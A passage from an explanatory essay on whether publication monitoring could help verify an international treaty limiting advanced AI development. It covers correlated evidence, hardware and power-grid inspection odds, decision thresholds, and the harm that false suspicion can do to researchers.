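Two findings often overlap only partly. Suppose the university had also deleted the team's web pages. Universities rarely delete the pages of active researchers, so among all teams, deletion might be 8 times as likely for those with a secret project as for those without one. But a team may also be silent because its members left for a company, and they lose their pages too. If 80 per cent of silent teams with a secret project lose their pages, and 40 per cent of silent teams without one do, the ratio among silent teams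 is only 2.

The AI Index, OECD.ai and CSET's corpus all use data from OpenAlex, so a fall that shows up in all three trackers may come from a single fault in OpenAlex. A procurement notice is more useful as a second source because it is published separately.

The 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, does a similar calculation for a state trying to cheat. If the state has a 20 per cent chance of getting past one check and a 5 per cent chance of getting past another, it has a 1 per cent chance of getting past both, provided the checks are independent. But if every method that defeats the stricter check also defeats the other, the chance is 5 per cent and the weaker check adds no protection.

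### Could publications help to verify an AI treaty?

Some researchers want states to agree to limit or halt the development of advanced AI. Each state would then need to check whether the others were complying, and one possible way is to read their scientific literature.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is the most positive about this kind of monitoring. It assesses 24 of the IAEA's verification tools, including a database that automatically collects news, official documents and journal articles. A public version for AI could hold papers, conference proceedings, patents, company announcements and shipping data on computing hardware. Krawec rates this version as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any state or company.

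The rating measures how easy the database would be to introduce, not how many hidden projects it would find. Krawec accepts that the database's coverage would be "unavoidably incomplete" and recommends comparing open sources with companies' voluntary disclosures and with outside inspections or measurements. This is good advice because those three kinds of information are less likely to share an error than three publication databases.

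Scher expects literature monitoring to work mainly against people who break the rules openly. Scher also thinks secret AI research would be harder to detect than earlier nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips.

Scher also guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. So many researchers would then have lawful reasons for not publishing that a group like the one in the example would attract no attention. Another of Scher's proposals, reviewing certain papers before publication, would delay some and keep others out of the record.

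The Oxford report relies mainly on computing hardware. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, whereas Harack and colleagues think data, algorithms and people are much harder to control. A known stock of chips also limits how much a country can cheat. If a country has a million chips and inspectors have verified what 950,000 of them are doing, at most 50,000 are available for anything else. Research ideas have no known total, so an analyst who has accounted for 95 per cent of a country's papers still can't say how much unpublished work exists.

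Harack and colleagues see a supporting role for satellites, intelligence and other methods that don't need the other state's cooperation. These methods can expose false or incomplete declarations. But it is far easier for a state to show what a declared team does than to show that no secret team exists.

Researchers disagree more about whether to monitor people. Harack and many co-authors, including Scher, consider it probably infeasible. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which Scher also co-wrote, proposes checking that the hundreds to thousands of people with the necessary expertise are not working on covert projects. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include monitoring where researchers work, and Scher co-wrote both.

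Other proposals mostly involve looking for buildings, chips and money. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, which include checking customs data, energy use and financial records but not monitoring publications. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using news reports and social media posts to find hidden data centres, especially alongside inspections.

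Checks on hardware have gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. They don't think inspectors could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state actively concealed it.

Random inspections could help detect a large hidden project. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, split into sites of 16 chips to avoid attention. The run would need about 130 sites, which could be hidden among roughly 235,000 places with a large enough electricity supply. Each random inspection would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding one. After 5,400 inspections, or 2,700 a year for two years, the chance of finding at least one would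 be 95 per cent.

The same method would be nearly useless against the five robotics researchers if they needed only one 16-chip machine, because inspectors would have to visit about 223,000 of the 235,000 places for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Publications might help here by directing inspectors to a particular university.

Published evidence is also easier to share than secret intelligence, because anyone can check a list of papers. Harack and colleagues point out that a government may be unable to reveal what its spies have found without exposing how they found it. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, but a joint technical body would give both everything it collected. If the two governments reached the same conclusion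 from those shared data, their agreement would be weaker confirmation than if they had used separate data.

### The costs of being wrong

If analysts miss a secret project, a rival may gain a military or economic lead while others keep to the rules. Harack and colleagues think states may refuse to sign an agreement if undetected cheating could threaten their security.

A false alarm can also do lasting damage. Suppose the robotics team is programming warehouse robots, but American officials conclude that it has joined a weapons programme and respond by classifying similar work at home. Chinese analysts would then see American papers disappear, this time because of real secrecy, and might recommend classifying similar Chinese work, which would give each side evidence for its fears.

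How sure an analyst needs to be depends on the action being considered. If missing a project does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, acting makes sense when the probability of a project is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). If missing a project is 20 times as bad as wasting a week on an ordinary group, a probability of 5 per cent justifies a week's further checking. If a false public accusation would do as much harm as a missed project, the threshold is 50 per cent. In the version of the case without a start-up, the correct figure of 39 per cent justifies more checking but no accusation. Counting one signal twice gave 65 per cent, which would have seemed to justify an accusation as well.

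When officials make an error about a whole group, individual researchers may be harmed. Under the China Initiative, suspicion of the Chinese state fell on scholars of Chinese heritage in the United States. A probability of 39 per cent for a team in China is not evidence against its former co-authors in America, let alone against other people with Chinese names. Name-matching errors add to the danger, since a database may list a military affiliation for the wrong person.

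Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Scher's catalogue of measures includes interviews, lie detectors and monitoring software on researchers' work devices, so a mistaken suspicion could lead to very intrusive checks. An analyst can reduce the risk by reporting on research topics and institutions without naming people, listing the ordinary explanations that have not been ruled out, and stating when the alert will expire.

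Applying the same procedure to groups in the analyst's own country would also help, because the analyst can often ask them why they stopped publishing. If 100 domestic groups triggered an alert and 97 turned out to have moved, lost funding or joined a company, readers of the next alert about a Chinese group would have some idea of how often such alerts are wrong. The rate in China could differ, but the measured domestic rate would be a better starting point than a guess.
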